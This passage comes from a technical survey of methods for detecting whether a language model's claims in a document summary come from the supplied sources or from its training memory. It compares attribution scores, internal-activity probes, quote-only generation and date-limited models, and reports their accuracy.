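One way to compare them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If *P* is the distribution over possible next words with the documents, *N* is the distribution without them, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD(*P*, *N*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *N* log₂(*N*/*M*)

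It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the examples below, the model writes each value as a single word, and all other values count as one alternative.

| Value | Probability with the note | Probability without it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.4 million | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1937 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Removing the note greatly changed the model's confidence in the repair cost but barely changed its confidence in the year. With the note, the model is equally confident in both values, so the difference appears only when the note is removed.

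*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure to score individual sentences of the source. The method deletes one sentence at a time and adds up the divergences over every word of the answer. Its average accuracy at finding the sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence was about 10.7% higher than that of earlier methods. However, the annotators marked sentences that support the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model took its answer from those sentences.

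### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues tested these approaches on claims whose origin they had labeled with their edited-source test.

| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Difference made by all the passages at the disputed value | 0.79 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Change in entropy | How much the passages reduced the model's uncertainty at that value | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
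| ConSens | Effect of all the passages on the sentence's perplexity | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Sentence likelihood | Effect of all the passages on the sentence's probability | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Sufficiency | How probable the sentence stays with only the cited passage | 0.67 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | Total of the passages' separate effects | 0.62 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | Largest effect of any passage | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
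| Necessity | Effect of deleting the cited passage | 0.59 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Entailment checker | Whether a passage supports the sentence | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| TrustMargin | Likelihood margin for choosing between memory and the passages | 0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

The smallest model, which had only six claims from memory, inflates some of these averages. Without it, the two best methods average about 0.77 but still lead clearly. Measuring at one word seems to matter more than the exact formula, since the two formulas performed indistinguishably. But the advantage over the whole-sentence likelihood was statistically significant on only three of the six models.

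ContextCite did no better than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.507 (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605) using 64 random deletions per claim. Abbas and colleagues ran the published version of ContextCite but reimplemented the other attribution methods, whose original versions might perform differently.

They argue that the results are weak because deleting a passage measures how much it contributes to a claim's probability, not where the claim came from. Other passages or the model's memory can often supply the same value. ContextCite's result therefore doesn't mean it fails at its original purpose.

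The model's confidence while the documents were in the prompt was also almost useless. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the disputed value had an AUROC of 0.502 with the documents and 0.731 without them. An evaluator therefore can't identify remembered claims from word probabilities recorded as the model writes a summary, and needs to run at least one more pass without the documents.

The best results also depend on the edited-source test having already identified the disputed value. In normal use, a detector would have to check every number in the answer. Doing this on Qwen2.5-7B lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668. Answers contained 3.8 candidate numbers on average, and the detector ranked the disputed one first in 51% of cases.

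### What the model knew and what it used

Comparing runs with and without the documents shows whether the model could have written a value from memory, but not whether it did.

Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could give the value in 220 claims even without the passages. Of these claims, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the other 205. The model was more than four times as likely to rely on memory when it knew the fact, but even then this was uncommon.

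This explains much of the detector's success. An evaluator who asked the model each question without documents and treated every correct value as suspicious would get an AUROC of about 0.67 on these claims, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.776 for the detector.

The detector's AUROC fell to 0.651 on claims that were part of the model's existing knowledge. It was 0.812 on the other claims, but that figure is rough because only six of them came from memory. The detector is weakest on well-known facts, such as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the origin of these facts is also the hardest to establish by other means.

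These figures also come only from cases where the passages contradicted the model's memory, so the detector may perform differently on ordinary summaries.

### Why flagging did not pay

A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 might seem good enough to warn readers about doubtful citations. Abbas and colleagues tested this by counting a correct flag as a gain and a false one as a loss. If missing a remembered claim is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging one from the source, and a share *q* of the flags are correct, the expected gain per flag is

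*qc* − (1 − *q*) = *q*(1 + *c*) − 1

Flagging is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). When the two mistakes are equally bad (*c* = 1), more than half of the flags must be correct. No model reached that level, however few claims the detector flagged. The highest share was 45%, on Qwen2.5-14B, so 55 of every 100 flags would cast doubt on a sound claim. The shares were low mainly because remembered claims made up only 1.2% to 15.7% of the total.

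The result changes if a missed claim counts more than a false alarm. If it counts three times as much, only a quarter of the flags need to be correct for flagging to break even. At that weighting, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, by 3% and 7% on two other models, and not at all on the remaining three. The largest reduction was 46%, also on Qwen2.5-14B, when a missed claim counted five times as much as a false alarm and 35% of claims were flagged.

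Even a correct flag may not help readers much, because they can't tell where the model got the claim by rereading the source. The detector might be more useful for choosing which claims to examine with an edited-source test, since it needs only two passes through the model for a whole answer.

The researchers also could not use the scores to estimate the overall rate of remembered claims. When they separated the scores into two groups without labels, they greatly overestimated the rate. Even with 150 labeled claims, the estimate was off by 4.2 percentage points, about half of Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate of 8.2%.

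### Teaching a model the facts first

Trinh and colleagues instead changed what the model knew while keeping the documents the same. They trained copies of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then compared each copy with the original model.

Their test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the texts used for the extra training and three from a separate collection the researchers had held back. They applied four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (which adapts leave-one-out to long documents) and TokenShapley (which scores individual words).

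A passage that helps a model answer a question should arguably keep its rank after the model learns the same information. But the rankings changed a lot. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, the methods scored 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so the lowest score was barely above chance. Some of the change may come from the extra training itself, which can affect a model's probabilities for reasons unrelated to the facts it learned.

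As expected, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the probability of the response, tended to give lower scores after training. TokenShapley's scores, which depend on the model's internal activity, changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues then tested whether they could use the scores to distinguish the two kinds of passages, using only questions that a model had learned to answer from the extra training. They assumed a low score would suggest that the model already knew the passage's content. The best method classified 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the cutoff didn't help, because the AUROC was also about 0.5.

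This part of the test is weak because its labels record whether a passage was in the training texts, and a model can still read such a passage in the prompt and use it. A method that correctly detected this use would be marked wrong. The test therefore shows that the scores don't indicate what a model was trained on, which is related to where a sentence came from but not the same.

The researchers also criticize the usual way of evaluating attribution methods, which is to delete the highest-scoring passages and measure how far the response's probability falls. Leave-one-out does well on this test because it uses the same measurement. A good result on the test doesn't show that a method can handle facts the model already knows.

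### Without access to probabilities

Most of these methods need the probability of a fixed piece of text under several different prompts. Anyone running an open model can calculate this, but developers of closed frontier models don't provide it, so Abbas and colleagues tested only open models, of up to 14 billion parameters. Sketching needs even more access because it uses rates of change inside the model.

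For a closed model, an evaluator could delete a passage, generate the summary many times and count how often the claim still appears. This would detect a fall from 90% to 10%, but distinguishing 1% from 0.1% with any confidence would take thousands of summaries.

A second option is to have an open model score the closed model's text, as ConSens does. Tang and colleagues traced conversations by GPT-4.1 this way and found the same advantage for repeated attribution as when a model traced its own text. This method can identify which earlier message contains the information, but it can't show what GPT-4.1 could have written without the messages, because the open model learned different information in training.

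In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute model on a closed model's prompts and responses. The substitute learns to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones, such as a response combined with part of a different prompt. A second small model then uses the substitute to choose the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence in the response. After training, the method requires no further access to the closed model.

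Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modeling. The substitute learns which prompt sentences tend to occur with which responses, so it can link a sentence giving the bridge's opening year to a response that mentions 1937, even if the model got the date from its training data.

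## Can a model's internal activity reveal the origin of a claim?

Anyone with access to a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while it writes a claim. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property of the output, such as where the claim came from. Probes score above 0.9 at distinguishing names a model recalled from names it read, in tests where only one of the two was possible. They are much less informative about claims that a model could have either recalled or read, such as the Golden Gate Bridge's opening year, because nobody has reliable labels for such claims.

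A probe learns whatever distinction its training labels make. If the labels record whether the documents support each claim, the probe is another support checker, even though its input is internal activity rather than text. Several well-known detectors use training labels of this kind, although their designers describe the detectors in terms of memory and context.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

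A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer adds two updates to the list:

*x*(after) = *x*(before) + *a* + *f*

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The update *a* comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, including tokens in the documents. An attention layer has many heads, and each head sets its own weights for how much information to draw from each earlier token. The update *f* comes from a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's list separately.

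*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common working assumption that attention draws information from the context, while feed-forward layers supply what the model learned in training. Other researchers have provided some evidence for this by editing a model's feed-forward layers to change the facts it outputs. If the two roles were fully separate, comparing *a* with *f* would largely show where a claim came from.

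But the division is rough. A feed-forward layer works on the list after attention has updated it, so *f* also depends on the documents, and attention heads can supply remembered facts. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) compared how much each head contributed when a model answered from an altered passage and when it answered from memory without one. Switching off the 100 heads most typical of one setting, out of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the model's score in that setting by 44% to 69%, depending on the test.

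They also recorded the output of the "memory" heads for a fact about one person and inserted it while the model answered a question about someone else. The model's answers then included the first person's details with a recall of 39%, compared with 7% when the inserted output came from random heads. These heads may be passing on knowledge that earlier feed-forward layers supplied. Either way, the attention update doesn't reflect only what the model read. Li and colleagues, in *Attributing Response to Context*, likewise found that both attention heads and feed-forward layers are involved in using the context.

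### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (2024) turned the working idea into a detector with one score for each kind of layer. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes both scores for whole sentences.

The external context score covers attention. For each head, one finds the source passage *c* that received the most attention while the model was processing a response sentence *r*, and measures how similar the two are in meaning:

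external context score = cos(*e*(*r*), *e*(*c*))

Here *e* turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

The parametric knowledge score covers the feed-forward layers. One converts the residual stream into a probability distribution over next words, once before the feed-forward layer and once after it, and measures the difference:

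parametric knowledge score = JSD(*p*(before), *p*(after))

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is also used to compare a model's predictions with and without its documents. The sentence's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

According to ReDeEP, a model hallucinates when it neglects the documents and relies too heavily on memory, so hallucinations should have low context scores and high knowledge scores. Tan and colleagues at Pegasi AI found this pattern when the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about financial reports. Hallucinated sentences had lower context scores at every head and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. However, ReDeEP had found that in Llama models the context score was closely tied to heads that copy text, and Qwen showed no such link.

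The labels came from a trained hallucination detector and two language models, which compared the responses with the documents. Nobody checked whether a hallucinated figure had come from memory. In answers about company accounts, I expect many wrong figures to come from misreading a table, and those would get the same label. The context score also partly measures whether the document supports a claim, because it compares meanings. If a summary says the bridge opened in 1937 and a head attends to the sentence of the note that gives this year, the score will be high whether the model got the date from the note or from memory.

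In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini's finished responses through Qwen3-0.6B and used Qwen's internal activity to detect hallucinations. The detector's F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 75.4%, about the same as the 74.7% for Qwen's own responses. Since Qwen's activity can't contain a record of how GPT-4.1 mini wrote a response, the detector apparently relies on how well the response fits the document, which Qwen's activity can reflect. GPT-5, given only the document and the response, did better, with an F1 of 76.9% on GPT-4.1 mini's responses and 84.4% on Qwen's.

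### FACTUM and the strength of recall

Dassen and colleagues narrowed the question to citations. Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, with one citation per sentence, and FACTUM analyzed the models' activity at the digit that names the source. It uses four scores:

- **Context alignment:** the cosine between the citation token's final state and an average of the document tokens' final states, weighted by attention.
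- **Attention to the first token:** the share of a head's attention that goes to the very first token of the input. Models often park attention there, and Dassen and colleagues think this helps them combine information.
- **Parametric force:** the length of the feed-forward update, ‖*f*‖.
- **Pathway alignment:** the cosine between the two updates, (*a* · *f*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*f*‖).

Suppose each list had only two numbers, *a* = (3, 4) and *f* = (4, 3). The force would be √(16 + 9) = 5 and the alignment 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling *f* to (8, 6) would double the force but leave the alignment unchanged. If *f* were (−4, 3), the force would still be 5, but the alignment would be 0, meaning that the two updates are at right angles to each other.

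The dataset is small. The 3-billion-parameter model produced 301 usable citation tokens, 93 of them hallucinated, and the 8-billion-parameter model produced 572, 107 of them hallucinated. A citation counted as hallucinated if a larger Llama model judged that the cited document didn't support the sentence. On a sample of 100, that model's verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of two people (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

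| Detector | AUROC, 3B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| FACTUM, four scores | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| ReDeEP's two scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Perplexity of the text | 0.638 | 0.670 |

The first two rows use the same simple classifier, logistic regression. With a different classifier, ReDeEP's scores reached 0.613 on the larger model, still below plain perplexity. FACTUM did better, but only a third of its flags on the larger model were correct. Dassen and colleagues compared FACTUM only with other methods that use internal signals, so it is unclear whether it beats an entailment checker that reads the sentence and the cited document.

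Surprisingly, parametric force (feed-forward activity) was stronger for correct citations than for hallucinated ones in both models, whereas ReDeEP's account associates strong recall with hallucination. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses its memory to corroborate what it has read.

I doubt the two findings contradict each other as directly as this suggests. ReDeEP's score measures a change in predicted words over a whole stretch of text. FACTUM's measures the size of an update at a single digit, where the model is choosing between source 1 and source 2. A model can state a supported fact and attach the wrong number to it, and FACTUM opens with an example of this. Strong activity at that digit might reflect corroboration from memory or just a clear choice between documents, and a correlation can't show which.

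The evidence is weaker for the further claim that larger models coordinate the two pathways differently. It comes from only two models, and in the larger one, correct citations had higher pathway alignment under two of the classifiers but lower alignment under the third, because each setup selected different features.

FACTUM's labels decisively limit what it can show about the origin of a claim, because they count a post-rationalized citation as correct if the document agrees with the answer the model remembered. If Dassen and colleagues are right about corroboration, the strong recall behind such a citation would even count in the citation's favor.

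### RAGLens and its features

The individual numbers in a model's activity are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list (more than 100,000 for Llama2-7B). It is trained to reconstruct the original numbers while leaving most features at zero. After training, many features respond to something recognizable.

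Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens from such features:

1. Run the documents and the answer through the model and record one layer's activity at every token of the answer.
2. Convert the activity into features, and keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer.
3. Rank the features by their mutual information with the label, and keep the best 1,000.
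4. Fit an additive classifier, which learns a separate curve for each feature and sums the results.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are hallucinated, and a feature is active in 40 of those 50 but in only 10 of the others. Without the feature, the uncertainty about whether an answer is hallucinated is one bit. Knowing whether the feature is active reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the feature were equally common in both groups, the mutual information would be zero.

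The classifier has the form

log-odds of hallucination = *β* + *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + …

where *zⱼ* is the value of feature *j* and *fⱼ* is its curve. Because the contributions simply add up, a user can see which features caused a flag. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, responds to numbers and times without support, and is often active at the word "of" in "at the age of" when the source gives no age.

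On answers by Llama2-7B from the RAGTruth dataset, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for ReDeEP. With Llama2-13B, it had 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method. The labels are human judgments of support, so entailment checkers are the natural comparison. RAGLens's balanced accuracy on the Llama2-7B answers was 75.8%, compared with 87% to 91% for the leading checkers on RAGTruth claims. These figures aren't directly comparable because RAGLens classified whole answers rather than individual claims, but they don't suggest that internal activity is the better evidence of support.

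RAGLens's features don't transfer between models, so each model needs its own autoencoder and classifier. A finished detector can judge text written by other models, as Tan and colleagues' detector can, but how well it does so depends on its training data. The table gives AUROCs for detectors built on Llama2-7B.

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
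| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

RAGTruth mixes several tasks and the other two sets don't, which probably explains why training on it carries over best.

Xiong and colleagues also tested how changing the source affects a feature for ungrounded numbers. A news story gave January 1 as the date to which eligibility for a military medal had been retroactively renewed, and Llama's summary gave it as January 1, 2021. The feature was strongly active on the year. The researchers then edited the story and ran the same summary through the model again. The feature stayed active when the story gave the year as 2023, but its activity dropped sharply when the year was 2021.

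They present this as evidence that the feature is specific to documents, which seems right. It also shows that the feature doesn't track origin. Editing the story after the summary was written can't change where the summary's "2021" came from, yet the feature's value changed as soon as the story agreed. In a second case, an answer about candy temperatures, the researchers removed the passages, and the activity dropped again. A signal of reliance on memory should be strong when the model has nothing else to rely on. These are a few hand-picked cases, but they support the same conclusion as the labels.

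### Training on origin

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the origin of a name. Their method, AttriWiki, gets the labels by making sure that the model has only one place to find it:

1. Take a Wikipedia passage and pick up to three of the names in it.
2. Ask the model for each name in three different ways without showing it. If any attempt succeeds, the name counts as known.
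3. If the name is known, remove every mention of it from the passage. The model then has to recall it.
4. If it is unknown, leave it in the passage and remove a different name. The model then has to read it.
5. Add an opening such as "The battle's victor is called" and record the model's activity as it completes the sentence.

This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The main probe applies logistic regression to a weighted average of the activity in all layers. Its macro F1 was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token the model wrote and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Part of this performance may come from the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68.

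The probe also worked on other question sets without retraining. It correctly classified 92% to 99.6% of answers that the model had to get from a passage, and 96% to 99.6% of answers to questions that came with no passage. A probe could pass both tests just by detecting whether there was a passage, so Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could already answer with unrelated passages. The probe still attributed 92% of these answers to memory.

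When the unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer, the probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and that of a more complex probe fell to 54%, close to guessing. Some of the complex probe's earlier success must therefore have come from detecting that the answer's words were in the passage. The label is also less reliable in this test, because the model might have taken the answer from the passage.

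Accuracy also fell when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge, as it does in edited-source tests. Macro F1 was then 0.77 to 0.81, still higher than that of a 2024 probe trained on such conflicts. The score dropped to between 0.37 and 0.63 for questions about companies and their products, a subject almost absent from the training data.

Kahardipraja and colleagues did train their probe on conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. The probe uses only the attention heads that copy text from the context, and it separated answers from the passage and answers from memory with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on three models. That is well above the 0.79 that the best probability-based methods reached on Abbas and colleagues' claims, although Kahardipraja and colleagues used different questions and short answers without citations. The heads' attention also pointed to the right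 word in the passage 84% to 97% of the time.

### When memory and the passage agree

When the model could answer a question from either its memory or the passage, the probe in Brink and colleagues' paper attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. They conclude that models overwhelmingly default to the context when both sources are available.

That may be true, but the 87.1% is only the probe's own verdict. There was nothing to check it against, because the method for making labels works by removing one of the two sources. Brink and colleagues point out that the result at least rules out a probe that merely detects whether the model knows a fact. It doesn't rule out one that detects whether the passage supports the answer. In every setting where the origin is known, the two properties go together:

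| Setting | Does the passage support the answer? | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name, left in the passage | Yes | Passage |
| Known name, removed from the passage | No | Memory |
| Known fact, unrelated passage | No | Memory |
| Conflict, model follows the passage | Yes | Passage |
| Conflict, model keeps its own answer | No | Memory |
| Both contain the answer | Yes | Unknown |

Even a probe trained on origin labels might learn only to recognize whether the passage supports a claim. Such a probe would get the first five rows right and would assign most of the last row to the passage.

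Misreadings would help to distinguish an origin probe from a support probe. For example, the mistaken claim that the bridge's repairs cost $900,000 came from the note, but the note doesn't support it. An origin probe should label the claim "passage", and a support probe should label it unsupported. In Brink and colleagues' error analysis, many answers were wrong even though the probe indicated that the model had used the appropriate source, which suggests that the probe isn't just checking answers against the passage. But a probe that only detected the presence of a relevant passage would give the same results, so a proper test would need invented facts and many misreadings.

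### Changing the activity

All the detectors so far find activity that correlates with a label, but this doesn't show that the model uses that activity to produce its answer. To test this, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the output.

Xiong and colleagues varied the strength of the feature for unsupported numbers and times as the model was about to complete the phrase "at the age of". The source gave no age. The model wrote "30" with the feature set to −20, "25" with it at zero, and "an unspecified age" with it at +20. Since the model stopped inventing an age when the feature was raised, the feature seems to act more like a warning that the number is missing than like the cause of the invention. These are again chosen examples, and Xiong and colleagues note that some features only become active once the model has written the error.

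Even an edit that changes a model's output may not reveal how the model normally reaches its answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route the model had not been using before. A model can also use a feature yet give the same answer without it because another route takes over, just as a second copy of a fact can hide the effect of deleting the first.

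The most thorough intervention concerns how a model decides to cite. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied a piece of internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much this moved the model toward starting a citation rather than ending the sentence:

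score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for an opening bracket over a period. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half the difference.

No single component controlled the decision. Corrupting one particular head removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Replacing the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks a name in the question when that name also occurs in the document, and that this match strongly influences whether it cites. The activity at the answer mattered less than they had expected.

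They then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. Across the full set of questions, however, strengthening produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, so these components seem to control the model's general tendency to cite. On questions that needed several documents, strengthening raised the share of fully correct citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

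This fits the tests with planted words, in which matching words also drew citations to unrelated passages. Van Dort and Heuss go further, saying that citing can be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering. Their experiment can't establish that because, as they acknowledge, they traced only the decision to cite and not where the answer came from. The two processes may share many components. The study covers one model and simple questions with one document each, but within those limits it shows that a citation can appear or disappear while the answer stays the same.

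### What a probe's verdict is worth

A "memory" result from an origin probe means that the model's activity resembles its activity in labeled examples where it had to rely on memory. The result's reliability depends on how similar the new claim is to those examples. Brink and colleagues used single names that complete a short sentence, and they report that the method works poorly when there is no clear name to examine. A summary's claim about why the bridge needed repairs is very different from those examples.

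As with the other detectors, a larger share of a probe's flags are false alarms when the model rarely relies on memory. If 8% of claims came from memory, half of the flags would be wrong even for a probe that correctly classified 92% of each kind of claim.

Running a probe takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activity anyway. Adding a new model to AttriWiki cost Brink and colleagues $2.33 in text-generation fees and took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor. But a probe is specific to one model, so a new version of that model may require new examples and retraining the probe.

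These studies analyzed internal activity only in open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters. Only the developer of a closed model can analyze its activity. Running a closed model's text through a small open model, as Tan and colleagues did, tests whether the source supports a claim, not whether the closed model took the claim from that source.

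## Can any method give a guarantee?

Several methods give guarantees, but none fully covers the instruction to use only the documents. Some guarantees come from how a system is built. For example, if a program can output only text copied from the sources, its output can't contain a figure that the sources lack. Other guarantees are statistical limits on how often errors occur, and they hold only if new cases resemble the cases used to set the limit.

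### Output that can only quote

The simplest way to prevent additions is to allow only quotations. A program can then search the documents for each quotation and reject any that isn't there. With the note about the Golden Gate Bridge, "The repairs cost $6.4 million" would pass and "1.7 miles" would fail. The search requires judgment only about small differences in spacing or punctuation.

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rule while the model writes. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. From then on, the program gives zero probability to every token except a closing bracket and tokens that continue a passage in the documents. A model that has copied "The repairs cost $6.4" can only add "million" or close the bracket.

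With this constraint, 98.1% to 100% of the bracketed quotes appeared word for word in the documents, across three small open models and four datasets. Without it, the share fell as low as 37.1%, for one model answering medical questions. The remaining failures seem to have occurred when a model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which didn't activate the constraint. A search of the finished text would catch these. On the dataset with the longest documents, the constraint roughly tripled the time per answer.

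Text outside the brackets is still ordinary model output, and it can change what a quote means. If a document says that the new steel "may last 50 years", a model can write that the steel will [last 50 years], and the quote will pass.

A genuine quote can also support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotes were genuine, but a language model judged that they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims about clinical guidelines. Most of the other claims had partial support. When the researchers looked for better quotes in the sections the model had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

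A system with no free text avoids these problems but still has to choose what to quote. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built one that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. They marked the most relevant words in 100 pairs of queries and passages, then tested how well different models selected the same words. The best F1 was 53.6 out of 100. The choice is partly subjective, so this score doesn't mean half the selections were misleading.

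Accurate quotes can still mislead when a summary puts them together. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) describes five such problems. Four involve broken references or missing context between sentences, and the fifth, "misleading information", covers cases such as a selection that conveys a very different sentiment than the source. Suppose a summary quotes only the first and third sentences of the bridge note. It would include the $900,000 for inspections but omit the $6.4 million for repairs, so a reader could easily conclude that the whole project cost less than a million dollars.

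Requiring a model to quote its sources limits what it can add from training, but if a model learned in training how a court case ended, the outcome can still affect which witness statements it quotes. If a program checks the quotes only after the model has written them, the words themselves may have come from training instead of the source, as they could with a famous speech.

### Choosing the passages first

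Attribution-first generation allows paraphrase but narrows what the model reads. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), each piece of text comes with a short list of passages to check. These lists cut the time people spent fact-checking by almost 50%.

If the writing step receives only the selected passages, no other part of the documents can affect the sentence directly. A model that receives only the sentence about the repair cost can't confuse it with the inspection cost. But it can still add the bridge's length from what it learned in training. Short extracts may even encourage additions. For example, the note's second sentence mentions only "the repairs", so a model that receives nothing else has to guess what the crews repaired.

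### Models that never saw the facts

A more drastic solution, used by researchers in finance and history, is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. The model then can't recall later events, because they were never in its training data. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that prompts forbidding later knowledge don't reliably work. The drawback of restricting the training data is that each cutoff date needs its own model.

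*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents models that learned both language and instruction-following from text with known dates, the earliest using text only up to 1999. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models of up to 4 billion parameters that perform nearly as well as ordinary models of similar size on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. The historical models go back further. The *Wieszcz-XIX* family (2026) uses only Polish text from before 1918.

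Knowledge of later events makes a measurable difference. Yan and colleagues had their models classify old news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. Trading on the answers of models trained only on earlier text gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20. The 2024 model, whose training data covered most of the outcomes, reached 3.65 on the same headlines.

**Testing for leaks.** One test measures how much a text surprises the model:

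bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(text) / length of the text in bytes

If the cutoff worked, texts about later events should be more surprising to the model. Yan and colleagues used a related measure on company news and found that surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise when they tested historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no historical cutoff, didn't show this rise. But an average over many events can hide a few leaks.

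They therefore also asked the models to explain 1,744 of these events. The table shows how often a model gave correct information that was not in the question, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

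TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero on events after its cutoff is almost meaningless, because the model also recalled almost nothing from before the cutoff. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained, failed to recall about 80% of events from before its cutoff, so it may have learned later facts that the test didn't detect.

Wrong dates caused at least some of the leaks. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced both to library records that can date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of old journals passed the filter. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that an early version of Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and that the released version has learned some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues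 list misdated documents and modern introductions or footnotes in old books as possible causes.

Yan and colleagues avoided this by filtering web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s but not after 2015, so the dates can only be too late, which is harmless.

Training a model to follow instructions can also give it modern knowledge, since people or current models usually write the examples. Levine and colleagues used Claude models for part of this step, and one version of Talkie then answered in listicles. The DatedGPT and TypewriterLM teams instead accepted an example answer only if its words came from a dated source document or a short list of function words. A similar filter would reject "1.7 miles" in a summary of the bridge note, because the note doesn't contain that number, but it would accept "The repairs cost $900,000".

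A date limit excludes later facts but not earlier ones, so a model with a 2013 cutoff can still recall that the bridge opened in 1937. Models with a date limit can also invent things. The 2024 DatedGPT model made up an answer when asked about Claude Code, which came out in 2025. These models are also much weaker than current ones, so a summary free of hindsight may contain more misreadings.

### Conformal filtering

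Statistical methods can make promises about an ordinary model's output. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete doubtful claims until what remains is fully correct with a chosen probability, for example 90%:

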